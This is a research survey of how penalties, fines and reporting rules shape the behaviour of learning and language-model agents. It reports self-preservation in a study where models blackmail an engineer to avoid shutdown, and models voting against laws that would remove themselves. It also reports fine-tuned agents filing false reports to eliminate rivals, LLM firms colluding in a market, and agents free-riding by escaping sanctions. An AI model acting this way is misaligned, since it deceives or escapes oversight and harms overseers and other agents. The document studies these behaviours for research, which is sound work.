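| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

With groups of two, GRPO made the model much worse than before training. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of the model's responses agreed. A baseline that didn't depend on the group gave an error of 0.131, so using the group average made the result worse in this case.

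GRPO with groups of eight avoided the collapse but still showed the bias. If people split 45%, 30%, 15% and 10% among four answers, the theory predicts that the trained model will give the two most popular answers about 67.5% and 32.5% of the time and drop the others.

A second experiment showed that a stronger incentive for diversity can reduce it. The researchers trained the model to write varied answers to open-ended requests, using groups of two and the reward that multiplies quality by distance. The untrained model gave an average of 4.33 distinct answers out of ten. GRPO reduced this to 3.19, and doubling the weight on diversity reduced it to 2.65. Team-GRPO gave 4.56 with the doubled weight. GRPO's individual answers scored higher for quality, 9.04 against 8.51, as expected from a model that has learned to repeat its best answer.

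### Team-GRPO as a difference reward

Team-GRPO gives each response the advantage

total reward of the group − K/(K − 1) × total reward of the group without that response.

The trainer calculates the second total as if the remaining responses were the whole group. The factor K/(K − 1) corrects for the smaller group having one fewer reward.

Apart from that factor, this is a difference reward whose default is to leave the response out. The second total doesn't depend on the response, so it is a harmless baseline. The first total includes the response's effect on the others, so the externality gets its correct weight of +1. On the two-factory lake, training would favor treating even without a tax, because dumping lowers the total by 1.

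In a group of two, removing one response leaves nothing to compare the other with, so Gao and colleagues estimate the baseline from the remaining response and the rest of the batch. When the reward depends on comparisons between pairs, Team-GRPO can reuse the comparisons that the trainer has already made. A reward from a judge that scores the whole group takes more computation, because the judge has to score the group again for each response, with that response left out.

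The "agents" in this theory are responses that one policy samples to the same prompt. A penalty on a team of agents doesn't cancel if the trainer runs the whole team several times and compares the runs. Suppose the five factories run four times, with zero, one, two and five of them dumping. Each dumper lowers the group's total by 7, so the totals are 0, −7, −14 and −35. The average is −14, so the advantages are +14, +7, 0 and −21. Training then favors the runs with less dumping, although each factory's reward still contains noise from the others' choices. MAGRPO, a multi-agent version of GRPO, takes its baselines from other runs, and Gao and colleagues list it as unaffected by the problem.

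### Charges that agents get back

A penalty can also cancel over time, whatever the training method. Trainers often use reward shaping, which means adding small rewards along the way to guide an agent toward a distant goal. They usually want these rewards to speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one kind of shaping has this property. The trainer assigns a number Φ, called the potential, to each state and adds the following reward at each step:

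γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward is worth for each step of delay. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward may change the best policy in some environments. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that, without discounting, the added rewards must sum to zero whenever the agent returns to a state, so that it can't gain from them by going around in circles.

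This guarantee is useful for shaping, but it means that a penalty of the same form can't deter harm. Suppose a regulator charges a factory 1 for each unit by which pollution in a lake rises, and refunds 1 for each unit by which it falls. If the pollution level starts at h₀ and ends at h_T, the total charge is

(h₁ − h₀) + (h₂ − h₁) + … + (h_T − h_(T−1)) = h_T − h₀.

Every level in between is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. This is a telescoping sum. If a cleanup at the end always returns the lake to its starting level, the total is zero whatever the factory does.

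For example, suppose a lake's pollution level goes from 0 to 10, 30, 20 and back to 0. At a charge of 1 per unit, the factory pays 10 and 20, then gets back 10 and 20. A factory that never pollutes also pays nothing overall, so the charge gives neither factory a reason to change, even at 100 per unit. The people who use the lake have still lived with pollution levels of 10, 30 and 20.

The result depends on several conditions, and changing any of them can make the charge work:

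- If nobody cleans the lake at the end, the factory pays for the pollution that it leaves behind.
- If the regulator charges for rises but doesn't refund falls, the factory in the example pays 30.
- If the regulator charges for the level at each step instead of the change, the factory pays 60.
- If the agent discounts the future but the charge omits γ, a small penalty remains. With γ = 0.99, the charges in the example add up to 0.59, because the refunds come later than the payments.

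Alqithami describes the penalty in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* as potential-based, but a truly potential-based penalty could not change which policy is best.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy. Wang's prediction bonus was a telescoping sum too and could change an agent's total reward by at most 0.1 per attempt, yet it ruined the training. One reason is that its potential depended on the agent's own predictions, which the theorem doesn't allow. Another is that the GRPO software normalized the rewards for individual steps, and the bonuses varied from step to step even though they nearly canceled over a whole attempt.

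### Changes that don't carry over to new situations

Even when training changes an agent's behavior, the change may be limited to situations like those in the training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this at Anthropic with fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

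Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas similar to the test. This reduced misbehavior on the test only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%. But direct training on such dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior in automated audits, which covered a broader range of situations. A trainer who looked only at the original test would have overestimated the improvement.

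Another set of examples, in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, carried over better. About 3 million tokens of these examples improved the test results as much as the largest set of direct examples, which had 85 million, and led to better results in the broader audit. The researchers suggest that this training worked because it taught the model why some actions are better than others. In support of this, misbehavior on the test rose to 19% when they left out the step that rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's principles.

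Most of these experiments trained the model to imitate good examples rather than subtracting a penalty from a reward. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning, but they did not test whether penalizing one kind of harm reduces other kinds. A trainer who uses a penalty would therefore need to test the model in situations unlike those where it was penalized.

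## Penalties that land on the wrong agent

A trainer who penalizes a model for its own response knows which model to penalize, but in a team of agents, or on a platform where many agents compete, someone first has to find out which agent caused the harm. A penalty deters an agent only to the extent that causing harm makes that agent more likely to be penalized.

### Five suspects and one fine

Suppose five agents share a platform, and each day one of them gains 3 by doing harm. If that agent didn't do it, another would. Each day an investigator names one of the five, and the platform fines the named agent an amount L.

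If the investigator picks a name at random, every agent pays with probability 0.2, whatever it did. With a fine of 10, an agent expects to pay 2 whether or not it does harm that day. With a fine of 1,000, it expects to pay 200 either way. The difference in expected penalty is zero however large the fine is, so no agent has a reason to hold back.

Now suppose the investigator names the culprit 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other four at random. An agent pays with probability 0.6 if it does harm and 0.1 if it doesn't. The penalty difference is 0.5L, and a fine above 6 outweighs the gain of 3. This is the earlier formula for flagged actions, L(t − f), with wrongful blame in place of false alarms. For n agents and an investigator who is right with probability q, the penalty difference is

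L × (nq − 1) / (n − 1),

which is zero when q is 1/n, the accuracy of a random guess.

Random blame deters harm a little if the harm would not happen without the agent. In that case, nobody pays if the agent holds back, so doing harm costs the agent L/5 on average, the same as if the five agents had split the penalty L equally.

The investigator's accuracy can also be misleading. Suppose one of five agents does 60% of the harm, and the investigator blames that agent every day. The investigator is again right 60% of the time, but no agent gains anything by stopping, because this one is penalized whatever it does and the other four are never penalized.

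### Finding the culprit in a failed team

Researchers who study teams of language models call this problem failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test for it, Who&When. The test contains logs of 184 failures by 127 teams trying to answer real-world questions. One hand-built team, Magentic-One, produced 58 of the failures. The rest came from teams that a program assembled, each for one question.

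Three experts read the logs and marked the decisive error in each, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This took them 84 hours, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed the difficult cases.

Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the same errors. No single method was best at naming both the agent and the step. Giving GPT-4o the whole log at once produced the best result for agents, 53.5%, but it named the right step only 8.7% of the time, which is worse than the 11.6% expected from random guessing. Having a model read the log one step at a time produced the best result for steps, 14.2%, but only 32.1% for agents.

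It is hard to identify the agent at fault partly because agents pass errors on. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to find the two birthplaces of US presidents that lie farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. A fine on whichever agent gave the final answer would not penalize the one that misread the result.

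The newer methods therefore reconstruct how information moved through the team. Guo and colleagues use a model to estimate which earlier steps each decision relied on and check whether the agent used that information faithfully. Knowing only which steps were connected gave mixed results, but adding the checks raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces the wrong answer back through the steps that fed it and looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and a model judges which correction would have made the task succeed.

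The table compares these methods when the investigating model doesn't know the right answer to the team's question.

| Method | Agent, hand-built team | Step, hand-built team | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues, whole log at once | 53.4% | 3.5% | 51.1% | 13.5% |
| Guo and colleagues | 58.6% | 31.0% | 66.7% | 54.0% |
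| Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

Liao and colleagues also used GPT-4o, so most of their improvement over the 2025 results must come from the method. Three newer open-weight models did worse than GPT-4o with the same method. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise found that five recent large models, asked directly, named the right agent in 45% to 68% of cases and the right step in only 3% to 22%.

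As of late 2026, the best result on all 184 failures comes from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), whose method identified the right agent 72.3% of the time and the right step 52.7% of the time. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reached 69.6% and 46.2% with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was also given the right answers in that test.

In a team of five whose investigator spreads its mistakes evenly, increasing accuracy from 53.5% to 72.3% raises the penalty difference from 42% of the fine to 65% and lowers the fine needed to outweigh a gain of 3 from 7.2 to 4.6. A penalty can work at the higher accuracy, although it still falls on an innocent agent more than a quarter of the time.

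### Where these accuracies may not hold

Blame is harder to assign correctly when logs are longer. On a test whose logs average 156 steps, Luo and colleagues identified the right agent about 52% of the time and the right step 22% to 24% of the time.

Scores are much higher on planted errors than on natural failures. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program that found 90.9% of planted errors but only 27.1% of the errors in another set of natural failures. Similarly, when a check by Guo and colleagues flagged a decision as a misuse of information, that decision was the decisive error 59.5% of the time in logs with planted errors, but 11.9% of the time in Who&When. Planted errors can also leave traces. In 636 of 811 logs from one collection, a progress record revealed the planted step until Guo and colleagues deleted the record.

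Mistaken blame may fall unevenly across agents. Suppose one of five agents does harm, and an investigator identifies the culprit only 60% of the time and otherwise blames the agent that gave the final answer. That agent is fined every time it is guilty and 40% of the time when another agent is guilty. The other four are fined 60% of the time when guilty and never when innocent. If an agent gains 3 by doing harm, a fine above 5 outweighs that gain on average for all five. But the agent that gives the final answer then loses more than 2 on average whenever another agent does harm. The papers report overall accuracy, which isn't enough to work out how often each innocent agent is blamed.

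A fine based on the Who&When definition of a decisive error can also miss an agent that could have prevented the failure. Suppose one agent makes a mistake, and a second agent, whose job is to check the work, lets it through. Correcting either error would have saved the task, but only the earlier one counts as decisive. A Shapley charge would divide the penalty between the two agents, whereas the fine would fall only on the first, so it would give the checker no reason to check.

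Attribution may be more useful for redesigning a team than for fining its members. All three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried were often wrong about individual failures, but they correctly identified which agent in Magentic-One made the largest number of decisive errors overall. A developer can use that result to decide which agent to improve.

### False reports against rivals

The agents in these logs were not trying to shift the blame, but agents that compete with one another have a reason to. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied what happens when a platform relies on its agents to report each other. They built three simulated environments, each with rules of conduct based on real policies:

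- In the marketing environment, each agent advertises a product on social media, and 64 simulated users vote for the posts they like.
- In the chatbot environment, agents compete in pairs to answer the same request, and five simulated users pick the winner.
- In the fishing environment, agents share a lake with 3,000 fish, which grow back more slowly if the agents take too many.

Any agent could report another for breaking the rules. A removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the run, which lasted up to 15 rounds.

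Half of the agents in each run were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad agents by fine-tuning a language model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to marketing, chatbots or fishing. They made others with prompts that told the agents to win at all costs, hinted that they could abuse the reporting system, or told them outright to abuse it. They made the good agents in matching ways, by fine-tuning on good advice and secure code or with a friendly prompt.

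Under the simplest rule, a single report was enough to remove an agent. When the bad agents were fine-tuned, this rule removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators in both the marketing and chatbot environments. The fine-tuned agents filed false reports against their rivals, although nobody had trained them to. Some wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a competitor, which no good agent did. Fine-tuning on more of the bad data led to more false reports, while adding competitors made no clear difference.

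In the fishing environment, the same fine-tuned agents mostly filed accurate reports. This is probably because a fishing agent benefits most from the removal of whoever is emptying the lake, whereas a marketing agent benefits from the removal of any rival, honest or not. Self-interest can therefore lead to accurate reports if the culprit is also the agent whose removal helps the reporter most. But agents prompted to win at all costs reported so indiscriminately that most of the fishing agents had been removed within three rounds.

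### Five rules for handling reports

Ye and Steinhardt compared this simple rule with four others:

- Naive: any report removes its target.
- Checked: a small language model, the verifier, looks at the target's recent actions and removes the target only if it finds a clear violation.
- Backfire: the verifier checks every report, and if it rejects one, the platform removes the reporter.
- RepVote: each agent has a reputation as a reporter, and the verifier checks a target only when the reputations behind the reports against it add up to a threshold.
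- EscRepVote: the same as RepVote, except that each further false report costs more reputation than the last.

Under RepVote, an agent's reputation is

(2 + valid reports) / (3 + valid reports + false reports).

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3, the threshold, so its first report alone triggers a check. EscRepVote replaces the number of false reports with k × (1 + 2 + 3 + …), with one term for each false report. For k = 3, the table shows the reputation of an agent that has filed only false reports and how many reports at that reputation are needed to trigger a check.

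| False reports so far | RepVote reputation | Reports needed | EscRepVote reputation | Reports needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.17 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.10 | 7 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 5 | 0.01 | 56 |

The escalation matters most for an agent that hides false reports among true ones. After ten of each, the agent's reputation is 0.52 under RepVote, but 0.07 and still falling under EscRepVote. If every false report counted three times instead, the agent's reputation would be 0.28 and never fall below 0.25, however long it kept this up.

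### How the rules compared

To score a rule, Ye and Steinhardt tracked the share of rule-breaking agents and the share of compliant agents that it had removed by each round. They plotted one share against the other and divided the area under the curve by the area that random removal would give. A score of 1 means the rule did no better than picking agents at random, and higher scores are better.

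| Environment | Bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing | told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing | abuse hinted | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing | told to abuse | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbot | fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
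| Chatbot | told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbot | abuse hinted | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbot | told to abuse | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing | fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishing | told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishing | abuse hinted | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing | told to abuse | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

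Checking reports helped in every setting except the last, where the two scores were equal. EscRepVote came first in only four of the twelve settings, but it was first or second in eleven. Its lowest score was 1.77, while the lowest scores of the other rules ranged from 0.72 for Backfire to 1.25 for RepVote. A platform usually doesn't know what kind of bad agents it will face, so avoiding very low scores matters more than sometimes getting very high ones.

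Backfire ranked first most often, always in settings where prompts encouraged the bad agents to abuse reports. Those agents filed so many false reports that removing false reporters quickly got rid of them. But Backfire did worse than the naive rule in two settings and worse than random in one, because good agents also file mistaken reports and the verifier sometimes rejects correct ones.

Suppose the verifier rejects one in ten of an honest agent's reports. Under Backfire, the agent has a 35% chance of surviving ten reports. Under EscRepVote with k = 3, nine accepted reports and one rejected one leave it with a reputation of 0.73, higher than when it started. In the marketing runs with agents told to win, Backfire removed about as many rule-breakers as EscRepVote did, but roughly twice the share of compliant agents.

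EscRepVote never removes an agent for a false report. It only makes that agent's later reports count for less, which reduces the private gain from false reporting instead of adding a charge. An honest agent that makes a mistake loses little. However, EscRepVote relies on other agents to report rule-breakers, which made removal slower in some settings. It needed less computation for checking than the Checked rule in eight of the twelve settings, but 71% more in one.

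The escalating penalties could hurt honest agents on a platform that runs for longer than 15 rounds. An honest agent with one rejected report in ten has a reputation of 0.36 after 100 reports and 0.06 after 1,000, because the penalty for each mistake keeps growing. A permanent platform would probably have to stop counting old mistakes.

The scores may also be somewhat unfair to the rules that remove agents fastest. Ye and Steinhardt count an agent as a rule-breaker if a separate language model finds any violation during the run. An agent that leaves in the second round has had little time to break a rule, so it is more likely to count as compliant.

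### Removal without learning

The scores measure which agents a rule removes, not whether any agent learned to behave better. Ye and Steinhardt did not train the agents during the runs, so an agent could adapt only by reasoning about the last five rounds, which it could still see. It also saw a list of removed agents, but not who had reported whom or which reports the verifier had confirmed. A bad agent therefore could not tell whether a removed rival had broken a rule or been falsely reported.

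Removing a rule-breaker reduces harm even if nobody learns anything, as suspending agents did in SWARM. On a real platform, though, the operator of a removed agent may start another one, and the benefit lasts only if the new agent behaves differently. An experimenter could test whether these rules deter harm by suspending agents for a few rounds, telling them why, and comparing how often they break the rules before and after the suspension.

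## Experiments with penalties on learning and language-model agents

The toxicity of SWARM's scripted agents stayed the same at every charge. Other experiments have tested penalties on agents with more ways to respond. Some learned from their rewards, some read about their fines in a prompt, and some could leave the group that imposed the penalties. The results range from near-complete success to agents avoiding the penalties or never using them.

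### A planner that learns what to tax

At each step, the tax planner in LOPT, the method by Hua and colleagues, sees the whole environment and every agent's action and reward. It taxes each agent a percentage of its reward and divides the money among the agents as allowances. An agent's new reward is

reward − tax rate × reward + its share of all the taxes.

The agents train on these new rewards, and the planner trains alongside them to raise the sum of the original ones.

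The simpler of the two test games is Escape Room. In the two-player version, one agent has to pull a lever so that the other can leave through a door. The agent that leaves gets a reward of 10, and any other move brings a penalty of 1. Nobody gains by pulling the lever, so self-interested agents stay where they are and get 0. The best possible total is 9. In a three-player version, where two agents have to pull the lever, the best total is 8. (The paper prints these two totals in the reverse order.) LOPT reached the best total in both versions and finished the game in one step, while ordinary policy-gradient agents failed completely. Agents that learned to reward one another came close to the best totals, but their results fluctuated.

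A planner can solve the two-player version by taxing the agent that leaves at 50% and giving the proceeds as an allowance to the one that pulls the lever. They then get 5 and 4 respectively, and each would do worse by changing its move. The allowance is essential because an agent that waits earns 0, so a percentage tax on rewards can't penalize waiting.

In the second game, Cleanup, agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they pick. Waste builds up over time, and apples stop growing when there is too much of it. Cleaning it up brings no reward. With two agents, LOPT came close to the best total reward on maps of 7 × 7 and 10 × 10 cells. The result on the smaller map is weak evidence for taxes, because ordinary learners with no incentive scheme did nearly as well. A cleaner with only one rival probably picks enough of the extra apples to make cleaning worthwhile.

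The five-agent version is a better test, with a map of 18 × 25 cells and apples that grow back much more slowly. LOPT did better than the three methods Hua and colleagues compared it with. In one game of 1,000 steps, one agent became a full-time cleaner and received large allowances, two only picked apples and paid heavy taxes, and two did both. Part of LOPT's advantage may be that its planner sees the whole map, while the agents see only their surroundings.

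LOPT met all five conditions for success. The agents could learn, and the planner set a separate charge for each agent in each situation, adjusted it according to its effect on the total, and fed it directly into training. A real regulator would rarely know every agent's reward or be able to retrain the agents.

### A tax formula with the wrong sign

The paper's tax formula would not have produced these results. It adds the paper's measure of an externality, the group's net loss of welfare, to the agent's reward. This loss is never negative, so the formula rewards harm. On the two-factory lake, where the loss is 1, the formula would raise the dumper's payoff from 5 to 6.

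A proof in the appendix uses the right sign and sets the tax rate at the loss divided by the agent's reward. For the dumper, that rate is 1/5, which gives the same tax of 1 that was too small to stop the dumping. Another proof there requires the payoff from harm, after tax, to be lower than the payoff from cooperating, which on the lake takes a tax above 2. The first proof's formula also never produces an allowance, because the loss is zero for an agent that does its part. The experiments could still succeed because the planner learns its taxes from their effect on welfare.

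Hua and colleagues prove two theorems about the planner, but both ignore the influence of other agents, a central difficulty of many social dilemmas. In the three-player Escape Room, an agent that pulls the lever while the others wait loses 1 and helps nobody. The externality is measured as if the others were already doing the right thing, so the measure can't explain how the group reaches that point. The agents did reach it in the experiments, but the theorems don't guarantee that they will.

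### Fines in a market with two firms

In the market experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the language models learned about their fines from their prompts, without further training. They competed in a Cournot market, in which firms choose quantities and prices fall as total output rises. The two firms made two products and could collude without communicating if each left one product to the other.

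The researchers modeled the market on a study by Lin and colleagues (2024). Each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and a product's price is $100 minus half its total output. Firms that act independently make about 47 units of their cheaper product and 27 of the other, and each earns $1,444 a round. If they collude by dividing the market, so that each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, each earns $1,800 a round, which is $356 more.

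In the runs with sanctions, a program checked each round's public results for four signs of collusion:

- the firms changed their output in the same direction at the same time
- their output levels stayed close together for several rounds
- one firm dominated a product
- a firm concentrated on one product.

A firm first received a warning. If the pattern continued, it paid a fine of 35% of its profit, then 75%, then 100%, with a minimum of $200. The last step was a suspension, for example for five rounds. A firm that had two clean rounds in a row earned a credit that it could use to lower its fine by one level.

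With Lin and colleagues' figures, the lowest fine takes $630 out of $1,800, so dividing the market stops paying if a firm expects that fine in more than 56% of rounds. At the 100% rate, the threshold is about 20%. Both thresholds assume that firms that compete aren't fined by mistake, which seems reasonable here. The program measures a product's concentration as the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares, which is 0.54 if the firms act independently and 1 if they divide the market completely. A firm can recover its good standing only at 0.65 or below.

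The table shows results for 90 runs under each set of rules. Collusion counts as severe when concentration or specialization is far above the level that independent firms would produce.

| Outcome | No rules | Ban in the prompt | Monitored sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

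The sanctions reduced collusion in all six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, including those where the two firms used different models. Between two GPT-5 Mini firms, average collusion on a scale from 0 to 4 was 2.93 without rules, 3.60 with the ban and 2.07 with the sanctions.

### What came with the fines

The experiment can't separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the information that came with them. Each round, every firm received a notice explaining what the program was monitoring, both firms' standing and how to recover. It included the advice to "diversify across commodities". Since the researchers measured collusion largely by how little the firms diversified, a firm that followed this advice would have scored as less collusive even without a fine. The ban also prohibited specialization, but its text never changed and included no feedback for the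 firms.

Over the 90 runs, the system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Suspensions, which removed firms from the market, were too rare to explain much of the improvement. The fines averaged fewer than five per run, so the threat of a fine may have mattered as much as the fines themselves. In one run, the notice for round 25 put a firm's penalty rate at 100% of its profits, although the firm had last paid a fine in round 11.

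Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied several parts of the system while choosing the final rules, including the prominence of the fines and the timing of credits, but they don't report the results. An experimenter could isolate the effect of the fines by running the same market with identical notices and fines of zero. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper, likewise distinguishes sanctions from what makes them understandable, proportional and reversible. It proposes experiments that vary how groups enforce rules and repair cooperation.

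The program also fined firms for the same features the researchers used to measure collusion. A firm could avoid fines and score low on collusion by making some of each product while still limiting total output to keep prices high. Total profit was 16% lower than without rules, which suggests that customers gained something, but the fines account for part of that drop.

The sanctions probably met the first four conditions for success, because the firms could respond and each paid a large fine for its own conduct. The penalty notices appeared in the models' prompts and did not change their parameters, so the effect might not last if the notices stopped.

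### Leaving the group that punishes

Unlike the two firms, which could not escape the market's rules, the agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) could opt out of sanctions. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a language model each chose between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and a group without sanctions. Each agent then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to its group's project. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the group's members.

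Every agent had another 20 tokens per round, which members of the sanctioning group could spend on sanctions. Each token spent either took 3 tokens from another member or gave that member 1. If all seven agents contributed everything and spent nothing on sanctions, each got 52 tokens per round, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

Punishment in this game can outweigh the gain from free riding. In a group of seven, an agent that keeps its 20 tokens ends up with 15.4 more than if it had contributed them, but it loses 18 if each of the other six spends 1 token to punish it. Each punisher gets back 4.6 tokens if the free rider contributes fully in the next round, but would prefer that someone else spend the token on punishment.

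An agent can avoid sanctions by joining the group that doesn't use them. The agent is worse off if that group is empty, because it gets 40 instead of the 52 it would get from full cooperation in the sanctioning group. But if six agents in the group without sanctions contribute 10 tokens each, a seventh that joins them and contributes nothing gets 53.7.

The table shows how several models behaved and how people behaved in the 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues that inspired the design. Free riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

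| Agents | Chose sanctioning group | Average contribution | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.9% (at the end) | 18.3 | – | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 69.3% | 0.60 |

The penalty applied only to agents that chose the sanctioning group, and the o1-mini agents increasingly left it. Their contributions eventually fell to zero, and they earned 39.8 tokens per round on average, about the same as if nobody had ever contributed. These agents did respond to incentives. One of them reasoned that the group without sanctions had no way to enforce cooperation, so contributing nothing would maximize its payoff.

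The other models mostly stayed, but punished less than people did. Llama-3.3-70B gave about 17 rewards for every punishment, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all. Neither had any free riders, so they may have had little to punish. But a free rider that joins later can easily exploit a group that never punishes.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that models that joined the sanctioning group more often also tended to contribute more. There were exceptions. GPT-4o-mini contributed well although it often chose the group without sanctions, while o3-mini with medium reasoning always joined the sanctioning group and contributed only 11.1 tokens. Because the agents chose their own groups, the overall pattern could mean that sanctions raised contributions or that cooperative models preferred the sanctioning group. Assigning agents to groups at random would separate these explanations.

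### Punishment in newer models

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones give mixed results. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on language models trained with collective rewards, compares Avalon-M1-Mini's behavior in a public goods game with and without punishment. Without it, contributions peaked at training step 100, collapsed by step 150 and only partly recovered by step 200. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed near the maximum throughout. The comparison doesn't show whether the threat of punishment or its actual use made the difference.

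Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found the opposite in several smaller open-weight models. Groups of four agents played a similar game for ten rounds, and no agent could leave. Giving agents the option to punish reduced last-round contributions in four of the nine models for which he could make the comparison, by as much as 53% of an agent's endowment. The models that spent the most on punishment had the largest drops, while two that never punished contributed the same amount with or without the option.

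Much of this punishment probably hit agents that were not free riding. In eight of eleven models, agents already contributed more than three-quarters of their points in the last round without punishment, which left few free riders to deter. Agents also lost many points to punishment. In the median model, the average agent spent 2.5 points per round on punishing others, and each point spent took 3 from the punished agent. The average agent therefore lost 10 points per round in total, while full cooperation adds only 12.

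Some of these models also barely respond to payoffs. In another of Bin Tareaf's games, an agent could accept an offered share of 100 points or refuse it and receive 40, so it should refuse any offer below 40. Only R1-Distill, the one model of the twelve trained for reasoning, did so reliably. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, including offers of 10. A penalty that works only by changing payoffs would probably have little effect on such a model. Teo (2026) similarly found in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that Qwen 2.5 models of every size kept their contributions steady or raised them over ten rounds, whereas people gradually contribute less.

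Reasoning may therefore make agents both more likely to free-ride and easier to deter. An agent that can work out that it benefits from free-riding can also recognize when a penalty is large enough to remove that benefit. The Avalon result is consistent with this, but nobody has tested it directly by raising the penalty step by step for models with different amounts of reasoning.

### Rules that agents write for themselves

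Agents that design their own rules may not make them enforceable. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), a group of agents agreed on a minimum contribution and wrote that the system would automatically deduct any shortfall. The simulation had no mechanism for doing this, so the agents read the rule and decided whether to comply. An evolutionary search over possible rules produced a more practical one, under which agents were supposed to spend a token to punish anyone who had contributed less than 10.

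Agents may also vote against penalties that would fall on them. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes votes on laws that would remove an agent from a group sharing a limited resource. When a forecast named the agent that a delayed law would remove, seven of eight models were less likely to approve the law if it would remove them than if it would remove a peer. The eighth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, never approved it. Adding a note about due process reduced every model's support for removing a peer, by 7 to 57 percentage points.

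A platform can avoid relying on penalties by making some kinds of harm impossible. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, had 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents barter three goods, and any agent could take its partner's goods without delivering its own. They compared eight sets of rules, including sanctions that agents paid for themselves and an adapted version of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' system. Mediation, in which a neutral program carries out the trade for agents that hand it over, held up best as the researchers added cheating agents. The strongest of six attacks designed against mediation cut honest agents' payoffs by 13.3%, but the market survived. Mediation doesn't depend on how agents respond to penalties, but it is voluntary, so an agent that wants to cheat can still look for partners who trade without it.
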